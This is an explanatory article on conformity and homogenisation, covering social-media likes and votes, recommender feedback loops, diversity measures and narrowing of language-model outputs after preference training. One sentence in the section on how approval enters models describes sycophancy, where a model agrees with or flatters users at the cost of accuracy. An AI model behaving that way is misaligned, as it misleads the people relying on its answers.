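# Conformity and homogenisation in AI systems and on social platforms

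## What do conformity and homogenisation mean, and how are they measured?

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a set of outputs, choices or opinions, such as the photographs on a website or the answers that chatbots give to a question. Conformity is a shift in what a person or an AI system says or chooses towards what others say or approve of. Psychologists studied conformity long before social media existed. Researchers now look for both conformity and homogenisation on social platforms, where likes and view counts reward some posts over others. They also look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train partly on ratings of their answers.

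The Instagram account Insta Repeat illustrates homogenisation on a social platform. Its maker, the filmmaker Emma Sheffer, takes travel photographs by unrelated people and arranges them in grids of twelve similar images: hands holding a leaf, drone shots of snowy treetops, or women reaching back for the photographer's hand. PetaPixel covered the account in *This Instagram Account Shows How Instagram Photos Look the Same* (2018). In Hyperallergic's *The Alarming Homogeneity of Instagram Travel Photos*, Sheffer says that familiar imagery on Instagram seems "almost encouraged by the monetization of popularity".

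*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The most common answer was that time is a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) put nearly the same request to 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers included a river. *Artificial Hivemind* also asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Two models from the Qwen family returned the same motto: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

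### Conformity as a process, homogenisation as a result

Conformity happens to a person or a system, whereas homogenisation happens to a set, and either can occur without the other. If the members of two rival forums each adopt their own forum's opinions, everyone conforms, but the two camps may drift apart and the overall range of opinion need not shrink. Conversely, two employers who buy the same program for screening job applicants may reject the same people without knowing of each other. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The models that produced the river metaphors did not see each other's answers, so that similarity may also have a common cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, or training on text that other models wrote, but they could not check because companies keep the details private.

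People conform for at least two reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, as when a tourist picks the crowded restaurant because the locals may know better. Normative influence means meeting others' expectations to gain their approval or avoid ridicule, as when a dinner guest praises a dish she dislikes.

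*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. Male students in groups of seven to nine said aloud which of three lines matched another in length. All but one student in each group were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 trials they unanimously gave a wrong answer. People ordinarily make mistakes on this task less than 1 per cent of the time. Under this pressure, the 123 real subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. Some of those who yielded had decided that the majority must be right. Others thought their disagreement was a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Both kinds of influence therefore seem to have affected the subjects' answers.

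Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by letting some students answer with a button behind a partition. These students made an average of 5.92 errors in the majority's direction, against 7.08 for students who answered face to face. Anonymity removed only part of the effect, although some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. Other students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors. The prize was for accuracy, but it also made them feel like members of a team, and about half mentioned an obligation to the others.

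Asch's basic finding has held up. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated his line test in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. It also found 38 per cent conformity on political questions. Still, the extent of conformity is easy to overstate. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's view of human nature, points out that about two thirds of the answers in Asch's critical trials were independent.

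### Where approval enters feeds and models

A validation signal is any sign of approval that a person or a model can adapt to, such as a like, an upvote or a preference rating. A like count can have both kinds of influence on people, because it is evidence that others found a post good and also a guide to what wins approval. A language model can adapt to these signals without wanting approval, because its developers adjust it to make the approved kind of answer more probable.

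Most large platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, meaning recorded reactions to content such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. They use a recommender system, which is software that predicts what each user will respond to and chooses or orders content accordingly. When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts and estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply to or share each one, and how long they will watch it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight set by the company, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The user's reactions then become data for the next round of predictions. A post that does well with its first audience can then be shown to a larger one. On Instagram, for example, videos that hold people's attention go out to more people, according to Index on Censorship's *How TikTok and Instagram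 hook Gen Z* (2026). An alternative, bridging-based ranking, favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree.

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its scores to train the language model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the second model and train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*,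 report that one version of Olmo 3, an openly published family of models, used about 6 trillion tokens for the base model's main training, 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs, and 105,000 prompts for a last round of reinforcement learning. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get many different answers.

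Training a model on ratings can narrow those answers. Raters may have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over unfamiliar text of equal quality. A model that learns from them may then show mode collapse, in which its outputs concentrate on a few high-probability answers. It may also learn sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. If developers repeatedly train new models on text that older models wrote, rare content can disappear, a process called model collapse. Work on pluralistic alignment, by contrast, aims to build AI systems that can represent many human values and viewpoints, not only the majority's.

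### Individual and collective diversity

Individual diversity is the variety within what one person sees or makes, or within one model's answers. Collective diversity is the variety across a population of people or models. Suppose two people use a music service that offers genres A and B. If both split their listening equally between A and B, each hears a variety of music, but they hear the same mix. If one hears only A and the other only B, each hears a single genre, but they have no genre in common. Their pooled listening is half A and half B in both cases, so researchers studying collective diversity have to compare users with each other as well as pool their listening.

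Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose four users each listen to a different genre, and a new recommender system then serves all of them genres A and B. Each user now hears two genres instead of one, but the total number of genres heard across the service falls from four to two.

Researchers therefore need data from many people at once. *More of the Same?* used the news results that 1,598 people in the United States got from Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, partly to see how much the results differed from person to person. *Investigating the diversity and stylization of contemporary user generated visual arts* (2024) reports that on the art sites DeviantArt and Behance, individual works remained diverse between 2010 and 2020 while styles became more alike. For language models, Schaeffer and colleagues use three scales from ecology,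 reporting diversity within each model, between models, and across all answers combined.

### Measures

If items fall into categories, the usual starting point is Shannon entropy. Writing p for the share of each category and ln for the natural logarithm,

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy (H) is zero when every item falls in one category, and it rises as the number of categories grows and their shares become more equal. Its value is hard to interpret, so ecologists convert it into an effective number, exp(H), which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy as the observed shares.

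Suppose 80 per cent of the answers to a question use one idea and two other ideas take 10 per cent each. Then H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.639, and the effective number is exp(0.639), or about 1.9. Three ideas with equal shares would give exactly 3. By this measure, the lopsided set is about as diverse as a set of two equally common ideas, even though it has one main idea and two less common ones. Schaeffer and colleagues warn about this ambiguity and read the effective number together with the largest share.

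Texts do not come sorted into categories. Researchers often use embeddings instead: a program turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average over all pairs in a set, so for 50 answers it covers 1,225 pairs. Jiang and colleagues relied on this average for their main results.

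Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that averages of this kind become less sensitive to diversity as it grows. In a collection with m equally common kinds of item, each wholly unlike the others, the average dissimilarity of two random picks is 1 − 1/m. This is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the effective number doubles at each step.

Their Vendi Score carries the effective number over to data without categories. One fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every item to every other, divides it by n and computes the table's eigenvalues, which here measure how the variation spreads over independent directions. The eigenvalues (λ) are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

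Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical texts therefore score 1, completely different texts score 2, and texts with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. Whoever measures diversity this way still has to choose the similarity function, which determines which differences count.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into variety (how many groups there are), balance (how evenly items are spread over them) and disparity (how unlike the groups are). A playlist of three styles of techno can match a playlist of techno, opera and folk in variety and balance, and differ only in disparity. An effective number based on shares alone would be the same for both. Su and colleagues collected 21 embedding-based measures and tested them on data in which they changed one component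 at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives on all three components.

### Baselines and wording

A similarity score means little without a baseline, the similarity one would expect without the effect under study. Sheffer picked the photographs for Insta Repeat because they matched, so her grids cannot show how common such pictures are, or whether Instagram made them common. One reader of the Hyperallergic article recalled that a camera company had collected thousands of snapshots many years before social media, and that these were also remarkably alike. This is only an anecdote, but it raises the right objection, because showing that Instagram homogenised travel photography would require comparable pictures from before it existed, or from people who do not use it.

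Answers to the same prompt can score as similar even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored about 0.70 because they shared a topic, a format and a tone. A score of 0.7 is therefore ordinary for two ideas on one subject, though it would be very high for unrelated texts, and researchers still dispute which baseline suits language models. People also give the same answers when a prompt allows few sensible responses. For example, many would complete "as busy as a" with the same word.

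Varied wording can also hide identical ideas. Older measures count distinct words or word sequences, so they can miss this similarity. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by a fully post-trained version. The post-trained model's stories were more varied in wording, with a score of 0.80 compared with 0.23, but more similar in content, with a mean distance between embeddings of 0.20 compared with 0.54. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues for this reason that diversity has meaning only in a context, and that the people concerned should specify which differences matter to them.

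Embeddings only partly solve the problem, because they also pick up some differences in style. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of diversity more than tripled, while the effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. That count is also uncertain, because the AI model that labelled the ideas could not classify about 40% of the answers to the most effective reworded prompts.

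## Do likes, votes and visible counts make people say similar things?

Nobody can observe how well a hit song would have done if listeners had not known it was popular. To study this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website where the same songs could gain popularity separately in several groups of listeners. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs from a menu, rated each one as they listened and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned them to a baseline group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds". People in each world could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

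The Music Lab experiment ran twice, with different participants each time. The first version arranged the songs randomly in a grid, and the second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both, participants favoured songs with higher download counts. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants who saw the grid had about a 20 per cent chance of playing the most popular song, compared with about 7 per cent for a song of average popularity. In the ranked list, the chances were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

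Downloads also became more concentrated. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all songs are equally successful, to 1, when inequality is at its maximum. In the ranked-list version, the coefficient was 0.19 for the baseline group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the grid version, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds. The layout may explain some of the difference between the two versions, because people may start at the top of a list.

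Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the baseline group. The songs that the baseline group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. The counts therefore made choices more alike within each world and less alike between worlds. Someone who saw only one world would find a clear consensus about the best songs, but could not tell how much of it came from a few early visitors' choices.

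Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list version with 2,930 new participants, 63 per cent of whom were 35 or older. The songs' success was about as unequal as before, but different songs succeeded. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery", which had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

The counts seem to have affected which songs people tried more than what they thought of them. In the second experiment, people in the eight worlds downloaded 40.1 per cent of the songs they played, compared with 37.7 per cent in the baseline group. Even this small gap may be partly because the counts led people to better songs.

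### Votes on what others have written

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a social news website where users vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments a single artificial upvote or downvote, so that quality could not explain any later difference. The artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average.

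The artificial downvote did not lower final ratings in the same way. In his blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that some users corrected the downvote while others followed it, and the two reactions cancelled out. This asymmetry suggests that people do not always copy what they see. The upvote's effect also varied by topic and by whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

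Both kinds of artificial vote attracted more voters, which could have raised ratings if the extra voters were people who like everything. But the researchers found little evidence that the votes attracted different kinds of people, and the proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion explains at least a significant part of the effect.

### Learning what to post

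Music Lab and the voting experiment concern reactions to things that other people made. Likes may also change what people make. On the reinforcement-learning account of posting, users try different kinds of post and repeat the kinds that win approval. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, express this idea as two rules. After each post, the user updates an estimate V of how well that kind of post does:

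new V = (1 − b) × old V + b × F

Here F is the feedback on the latest post, and b, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives it. With b = 0.5, a user who expected feedback of 10 and received 20 would expect 15 next time. The second rule gives the probability that the next post will be of kind k:

P(k) = exp(cVₖ) / Σ exp(cVᵢ)

The sum runs over all the kinds of post the user could make. If c is close to zero, the user posts almost at random, and if c is large, the user nearly always posts whatever kind has done best. The user doesn't have to plan this or even notice it.

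The account holds only if audiences reward some posts more than others and users respond to the difference. There is good evidence for the first condition. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an analysis by Brady and colleagues of Twitter debates on contentious subjects, in which each word with both a moral and an emotional meaning raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20 per cent. If users learn from such rewards, their posts should become more indignant.

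Evidence for the second came later. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) noted that few studies had tested the common comparison between social media and a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards. They applied models of reward learning to more than a million posts.

In *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media*, Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) studied whether feedback affects what people write about. They followed about 7,000 active users on Reddit and about 6,900 on Twitter for six months in 2016. For each post, they estimated the probability that the user's next post would be on the same topic, given the comments or retweets the post received. A simple correlation would mislead because an election, for example, can both attract retweets and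 keep people writing about politics, so they also estimated how much each topic was in the news each day and each user's own tendency to stay on a topic.

They found that feedback influenced 33 per cent of the Reddit users and 14 per cent of the Twitter users. Most of those affected tended to continue with a topic that had drawn a lot of feedback, but the effect on the probability of continuing was at most 14 per cent. Most of the active users therefore did not noticeably adapt their topics to their audience. The result does not show whether feedback changes the opinions users express on a topic.

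### From expressed to private opinions

People can post a popular opinion without believing it, but social feedback theory holds that they may come to believe it. As Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022) describe the theory in *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, people learn which opinion the people around them reward, and gradually internalise it.

In *When Posting Is Believing*, Winter and colleagues looked for both steps in an experiment with 302 students in Amsterdam. The students read two news articles about a proposed ban on bicycle-sharing services. Some then saw a poll in which about 85 per cent of students supported the ban, together with comments in favour. Others saw an equally large majority against it, and a third group saw no majority. All the students then wrote their own opinion in a Facebook group, on a forum under a nickname or in a private text document.

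The researchers scored each statement from −1, if every point was against the ban, to +1, if every point was in favour. Students who saw a majority for the ban averaged −0.01, and those who saw a majority against it averaged −0.11. The difference is statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the students who saw no majority. Writing under one's own name on Facebook did not clearly increase conformity compared with writing in the forum or the private document. This suggests the students treated the majority's view partly as information, since writing in a private document offers little chance of winning approval.

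The students also reported their attitude to the ban just before and some time after writing. What they wrote helped predict their later attitude, even after the researchers accounted for the earlier one. People therefore seem to move slightly further in the direction of what they have said. However, every student wrote something, so the researchers could not tell how attitudes would have changed without writing.

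### When the majority is announced

The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole lets researchers study majorities outside the laboratory. Users describe an everyday dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters can use standard abbreviations to blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone or clear everyone. After 18 hours, software adds up the upvotes for each judgement and displays the winner beside the post's title as the verdict. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments made before and after the verdict in 4,695 threads, with about 4 million comments in total.

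The researchers found that disagreement within each thread, measured by the entropy of the judgements, stayed about the same on average after the verdict appeared. If people simply followed the majority, it should have fallen. However, the measure covers all comments up to a given moment, so a change in later commenters' judgements would shift it only slowly.

They therefore also compared comments from the 12 hours before and after the verdict. When the verdict concerned only the poster, newcomers gave the majority's judgement slightly more often than people had just before the verdict appeared. When it blamed or cleared everyone involved, newcomers gave that judgement less often. After all four kinds of verdict, a larger share of comments contained no explicit judgement.

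Goglia and colleagues describe the overall pattern as anti-conformity, but they also report no collective trend towards or away from the majority. They caution that the data cannot establish what effect the verdict had. People who arrive after 18 hours may differ from those who come early, and Reddit's ordering of comments affects what each of them sees. Early commenters could also have been influenced, because they could read one another's judgements. Only about 1 per cent of users came back to give a new judgement, so the study mostly compares different people and provides little evidence about changes of mind.

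### Do likes favour the middle or the extremes?

Whether adapting to likes makes people's posts more moderate depends on who gives the likes and for what. Konovalova and colleagues simulated a user who can post at any of five positions, from one political extreme to the other. The user has 50 contacts spread evenly over the five positions, and each contact is less likely to like a post the further it is from their own view. With the paper's settings, a post in the middle gets about 18 likes on average, compared with about 14 for a post at either extreme, because people on both sides are fairly close to the middle.

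The simulated users started with no preference, so 40 per cent of their first posts were at one of the two extremes. After 20 posts, this share fell to 29 per cent. Likes alone therefore made these users only slightly more moderate.

Adding a dislike count had a much stronger effect, reducing the share of extreme posts to 10 per cent. With both counts, a moderate post can expect about 18 likes and 2 dislikes, while an extreme one can expect about 14 likes and 13 dislikes. A like count alone doesn't show this opposition, because a contact who hates a post and a contact who never saw it both add nothing to the total. Likes alone therefore favour extreme opinions only compared with a system that also counts dislikes.

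The researchers tested this prediction on 600 people, who chose repeatedly among five options and earned a bonus based on their points. The points followed the same probabilities as the likes and dislikes in the simulation. Extreme options made up 27 per cent of choices when people could only gain points and 13 per cent when they could also lose them. This shows that people learn from such feedback roughly as the model predicts. But the participants expressed no opinions, and people with convictions may not switch positions as readily as people choosing among unlabelled options.

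*Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024) models people whose private opinions never change, but who enjoy receiving likes and may post something they do not believe to get them. They give likes only to posts that exactly match their own opinion. They also enjoy seeing their own opinion do well and dislike seeing other opinions do well, especially those far from their own.

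Suppose 100 people all follow one another, and on some issue 45 are for, 45 are against and 10 are neutral. Each like on a post is worth 2 points to the poster. An honest post earns 1 extra point per like, while a dishonest one loses 1 point per like for each step away from the poster's real opinion. A neutral person who posts honestly gets about 10 likes at 3 points each, or 30 points. Siding with either camp brings about 45 likes at 1 point each, or 45 points. All the neutral people therefore take sides, and the posts split evenly between for and against.

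Now suppose that 70 people are neutral and 15 stand on each side. A partisan who posts honestly earns about 15 × 3 = 45 points, but would earn about 70 by posting something neutral. So every post is neutral, although 30 people privately disagree.

In the first case the posts are more polarised than the population, and in the second they are more united. Fewer opinions remain visible in both cases, with the effective number falling from about 2.6 to 2 in the first and from about 2.3 to 1 in the second. Polarisation and homogenisation can therefore happen together, as they do in the first case. Kanik and Hakobyan also prove that users in their model never post an opinion that nobody holds, so pursuing likes can make existing opinions more or less common but cannot add new ones.

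The neutral people in the first case may also be caught in what Kanik and Hakobyan call a popularity trap. Each of them gains likes by taking sides, whatever the others do. But once they all do, nobody posts the neutral opinion any more, and they see only opinions they disagree with. On an intense topic, this loss can outweigh the extra likes, and they would all be better off if they could agree to be honest. On a light topic, such as food or fashion, opposing posts bother people less, and everyone can gain overall.

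Kanik and Hakobyan distinguish this behaviour from conformity, which they define as a wish to be like others. Their users instead want people who share their opinion to keep posting it. But these users do conform in the broader sense of moving towards what others approve of.

The two models differ mainly in how they treat moderate views. Konovalova and colleagues let people like posts that are close to their own view, so a moderate post collects likes from both sides. Kanik and Hakobyan require an exact match, so the largest group always offers the most likes and moderate views have no special advantage. Konovalova and colleagues tested their assumption on 633 Spanish politicians and found that the politicians were less likely to retweet a tweet the further it was from their own position. Kanik and Hakobyan offer no comparable data, so their results are best read as showing what a preference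 for popularity could do.

### Whose approval?

Users get likes only from people who see their posts, and these people may not resemble society. Kanik and Hakobyan show that this can make people more honest. If all of someone's followers share that person's opinion, pretending to hold another one gets no likes. Something similar happens when a platform shows each post only to people who agree with it and limits how many of them see it. In the example with 10 neutral people, if every post reaches at most five people who agree with it, a neutral post and a partisan post both get five likes, so a neutral person is better off being honest. If posts can reach 60 such people, a neutral person is again better off taking a side.

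A like-minded audience can also make opinions diverge. Konovalova and colleagues simulated two groups on opposite sides of an issue, in which users heard more often from their own group than from the other, and found that the groups polarised. After 50 posts, 38 per cent of posts were extreme when users saw only likes, and 19 per cent when they also saw dislikes. But when users took dislikes as a sign that they had annoyed the opposing group, the figure rose to 54 per cent. Dislikes can therefore discourage or encourage extreme posts, depending on whose approval users want.

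There is some evidence that people respond most to the audience that matters to them. In the Amsterdam experiment, students internalised their statements slightly more after posting to a group for their own degree subject than to one for the whole university. Online approval also tends to come from one's own side. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, cites work by Brady and colleagues showing that moral and emotional language helped political messages spread more within ideological networks than between them.

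The opinions visible on a platform can misrepresent what most people think. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* describes a model in which people learn from approval and disapproval whether to speak. If members of a majority meet enough disapproval, they may fall silent, and a well-organised minority can then dominate the discussion. Someone who conforms to the opinions still visible would move away from the majority view.

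## Do recommender systems make people's choices and opinions more alike?

In the ranked version of the Music Lab experiment, everyone in a world chose from the same list of songs. A recommender system makes a separate list for each user, but it can still draw everyone towards the same items because it usually bases each list on what other users have chosen.

### Collaborative filtering and popularity bias

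Collaborative filtering recommends things to one person based on other people's choices. It assumes that people who have made similar choices so far will continue to do so. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of Peter, who likes three films. The system finds three other users who liked the same films and counts how many of them liked each other film. All three liked *Forrest Gump*, so it becomes Peter's top recommendation. Two liked *Pulp Fiction*, which comes second. The system needs no information about the films themselves.

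A more compact method became dominant around the time of the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that began in 2006. It gives each user u a list of numbers p, gives each item i a list of numbers q, and predicts how much the user will like the item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

s(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ

Suppose two numbers describe each user and each film, one running from horror (−1) to romance (+1) and the other from comedy (−1) to drama (+1). For a user at (0.9, 0.8), a romantic drama at (0.9, 0.7) scores (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 1.37, while a comic horror film at (−0.8, −0.9) scores −1.44. Real systems typically use between 20 and 100 numbers and learn them from past choices, so nobody has to decide in advance what each number stands for. Many current systems use neural networks to produce the lists of numbers for users and items, but still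 recommend items by comparing the two lists.

Both methods are prone to popularity bias, a tendency to favour items that are already popular. A film that millions of people have seen will turn up among the favourites of almost any three users, while one that few have seen will rarely turn up, even if Peter would love it. The system also learns little from Peter not having watched it, because he may have rejected it or never come across it.

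### The feedback loop

Recommendations affect what people click on, and the clicks become training data for the next recommendations. Suppose a music service has two equally good songs. By chance, song A has 60 plays and song B has 40, and the service recommends whichever has more. In each round, 100 people play one song each. Half follow the recommendation, and the other half choose for themselves and split evenly between the two songs.

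Song A therefore gets 50 + 25 = 75 new plays and song B gets 25, which brings the totals to 135 and 65. A is still ahead, so the service recommends it again. After the second round, A has 210 plays and B has 90. A's share has risen from 60 to 70 per cent and will approach 75 per cent if the rounds continue. The effective number of songs has fallen from 1.96 to 1.84. If everyone followed the recommendation, A would have 87 per cent of all plays after two rounds, and its share would approach 100 per cent.

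The play counts don't show that many of A's plays came from the recommendation. If B had started with 60 plays, it would have become the hit, much as different songs succeeded in different Music Lab worlds.

This imaginary service recommends the same song to everyone. A personalised service also has a feedback loop for each user, so a jazz listener may get more and more jazz while a metal listener gets more and more metal. Each would then hear less variety, but they would not become more alike. Feedback can therefore make users more or less alike, depending on how much the system relies on overall popularity and on each user's own history.

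### Early findings on sales and behaviour

Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) is an early source for the idea that recommendations can lead individual shoppers to a wider range of products even while concentrating total sales on fewer of them. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues' *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that Lee and Hosanagar later found both effects in experiments on a real shopping site.

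This happens when shoppers each choose a wider range of products but all add the same ones, such as a few bestsellers. Similarly, the four music listeners in the earlier example were all served the same two genres.

A recommender system can also narrow what each person chooses while widening the range of choices across a service. Suppose four people all listen to genres A and B, and the system then steers each of them to only one genre, different for each person. Each person now hears one genre instead of two, but the number heard across the service rises from two to four. Barlacchi and colleagues cite two studies of Spotify that found recommendations made listening less diverse over time, which fits the narrowing of each person's choices.

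Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt were more pessimistic in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). "Algorithmic confounding" is the problem in the music example, where the training data mix users' own preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations. They concluded that this loop could make users' behaviour more alike without making users better off. If so, more similar behaviour would not necessarily mean that the system had found things everyone enjoys.

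### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Platforms rarely let outside researchers run long experiments, so most research on the feedback loop uses simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues began with the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. They trained several recommender systems on the first six months of purchases, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the systems every month.

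For each purchase, a simulated shopper follows the recommender system with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and picks one of the 20 categories it suggests. Otherwise, the shopper picks from a mixture of generally popular categories (40 per cent), categories they have bought before (40 per cent) and random unfamiliar ones (20 per cent). Runs with an adoption rate of zero provide the baseline.

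The researchers measured how alike two shoppers were by dividing the number of categories both had bought by the number that at least one had bought. If one shopper bought coffee, vitamins and socks and another bought coffee, vitamins and lamps, their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

The results depended on the recommender system. With LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and their purchases, average overlap rose by as much as 110 per cent as the adoption rate went from zero to one. It also rose sharply with MultiVAE, a neural network that learns hidden patterns in purchase histories. But overlap fell at high adoption rates with Item-KNN, which recommends things that people tend to buy along with the user's earlier purchases. It also fell, by up to 33 per cent, with NeuMF, a neural-network version of the method that multiplies lists of numbers.

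LightGCN made shoppers' purchases more alike because it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF increased purchases across all categories, although its extra sales in niche categories came mainly from people who already bought them. Both NeuMF and Item-KNN reduced the overlap between shoppers' purchases. NeuMF predicted purchases most accurately and Item-KNN was the least accurate of the personalised systems, so accuracy may not explain the reduction.

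Nearly all the systems reproduced the paradox, with individual diversity increasing and collective diversity falling as adoption rose. Collective diversity fell by up to 28 per cent with LightGCN. With NeuMF, it fell at first but was back near the baseline when shoppers followed every recommendation. Individual diversity increased almost entirely among medium and heavy buyers. It hardly changed among the shoppers who bought least, perhaps because the systems had too little data about them.

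However, the study's measure of individual diversity captures what Su and colleagues call balance, but not variety. The researchers used the Gini coefficient of each shopper's purchases and counted only the categories that the shopper had bought at least once. Someone who buys only coffee therefore has a coefficient of 0, which counts as perfectly diverse, and so does someone who buys twenty categories equally often. Shoppers can score as more diverse just by spreading their purchases more evenly over the same categories.

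*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recommender systems using data on 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. On Last.fm, one system, SpectralCF, made individuals' listening more evenly spread across artists, but artists gained almost no new listeners. The researchers interpret this as people redistributing their attention among artists they already knew.

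The largest increases in overlap were on Amazon, where three of the eight systems more than doubled the overlap between shoppers as adoption rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When adoption of SpectralCF's recommendations rose from 20 to 80 per cent, coffee purchases grew by 36 per cent and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. On Last.fm, overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15 per cent, and with Item-KNN it fell slightly.

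The type of item may explain part of this difference. The Amazon data had 1,448 categories, while the Last.fm data had 9,254 artists, so listeners had far more ways to differ. Two shoppers who buy different brands of coffee count as having bought the same thing, which makes Amazon customers look more alike than they are.

In the 2026 simulations, individual diversity fell steadily from month to month at every adoption rate, including zero. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gains from recommendations are illusory. But the simulated users tend to repeat earlier choices and pick popular items even when they ignore the recommender system, so their own habits may have caused the decline. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users who follow it with users who don't. On Last.fm, those who followed it more often still spread their listening more evenly at the end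 of the two years.

The simulations leave out prices, brands and novelty, which real shoppers also care about. They show that the same feedback loop can make people more or less alike, depending on the system and the catalogue, but they cannot show how large the effect is on any real platform.

### Echo chambers and convergence

One account is that recommender systems create echo chambers, in which people meet only opinions like their own. This increases agreement within groups and distance between them. Another account is that recommender systems show everyone the same popular content, which makes people more alike across society.

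A simple model from De Pasquale and colleagues can produce both outcomes. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommended item expresses an opinion r. After seeing the item, the user moves a small step towards it:

new x = (1 − a) × old x + a × r

The number a sets the step size. An echo-chamber pattern appears if, for example, a = 0.1 and the system is designed to please users by showing items with r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items with r = 0 to everyone else. Two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 almost agree, but after ten items they are at about 0.83 and 0.17. Two users on the same side who start at 0.55 and 0.65 go from 0.10 apart to about 0.03 apart over the same number of items.

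Now suppose everyone sees the same items, all with r = 0.6. Two users who start at 0.2 and 0.8 end up at about 0.46 and 0.67 after ten items. Users change their minds by the same rule as before, and only the recommendations differ.

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, use a model that includes friends who influence one another and creators who adapt to their audiences. In this model, opinions form clusters when the system always recommends the content closest to a user's own opinion, and they cluster more when the recommended content has more influence on users.

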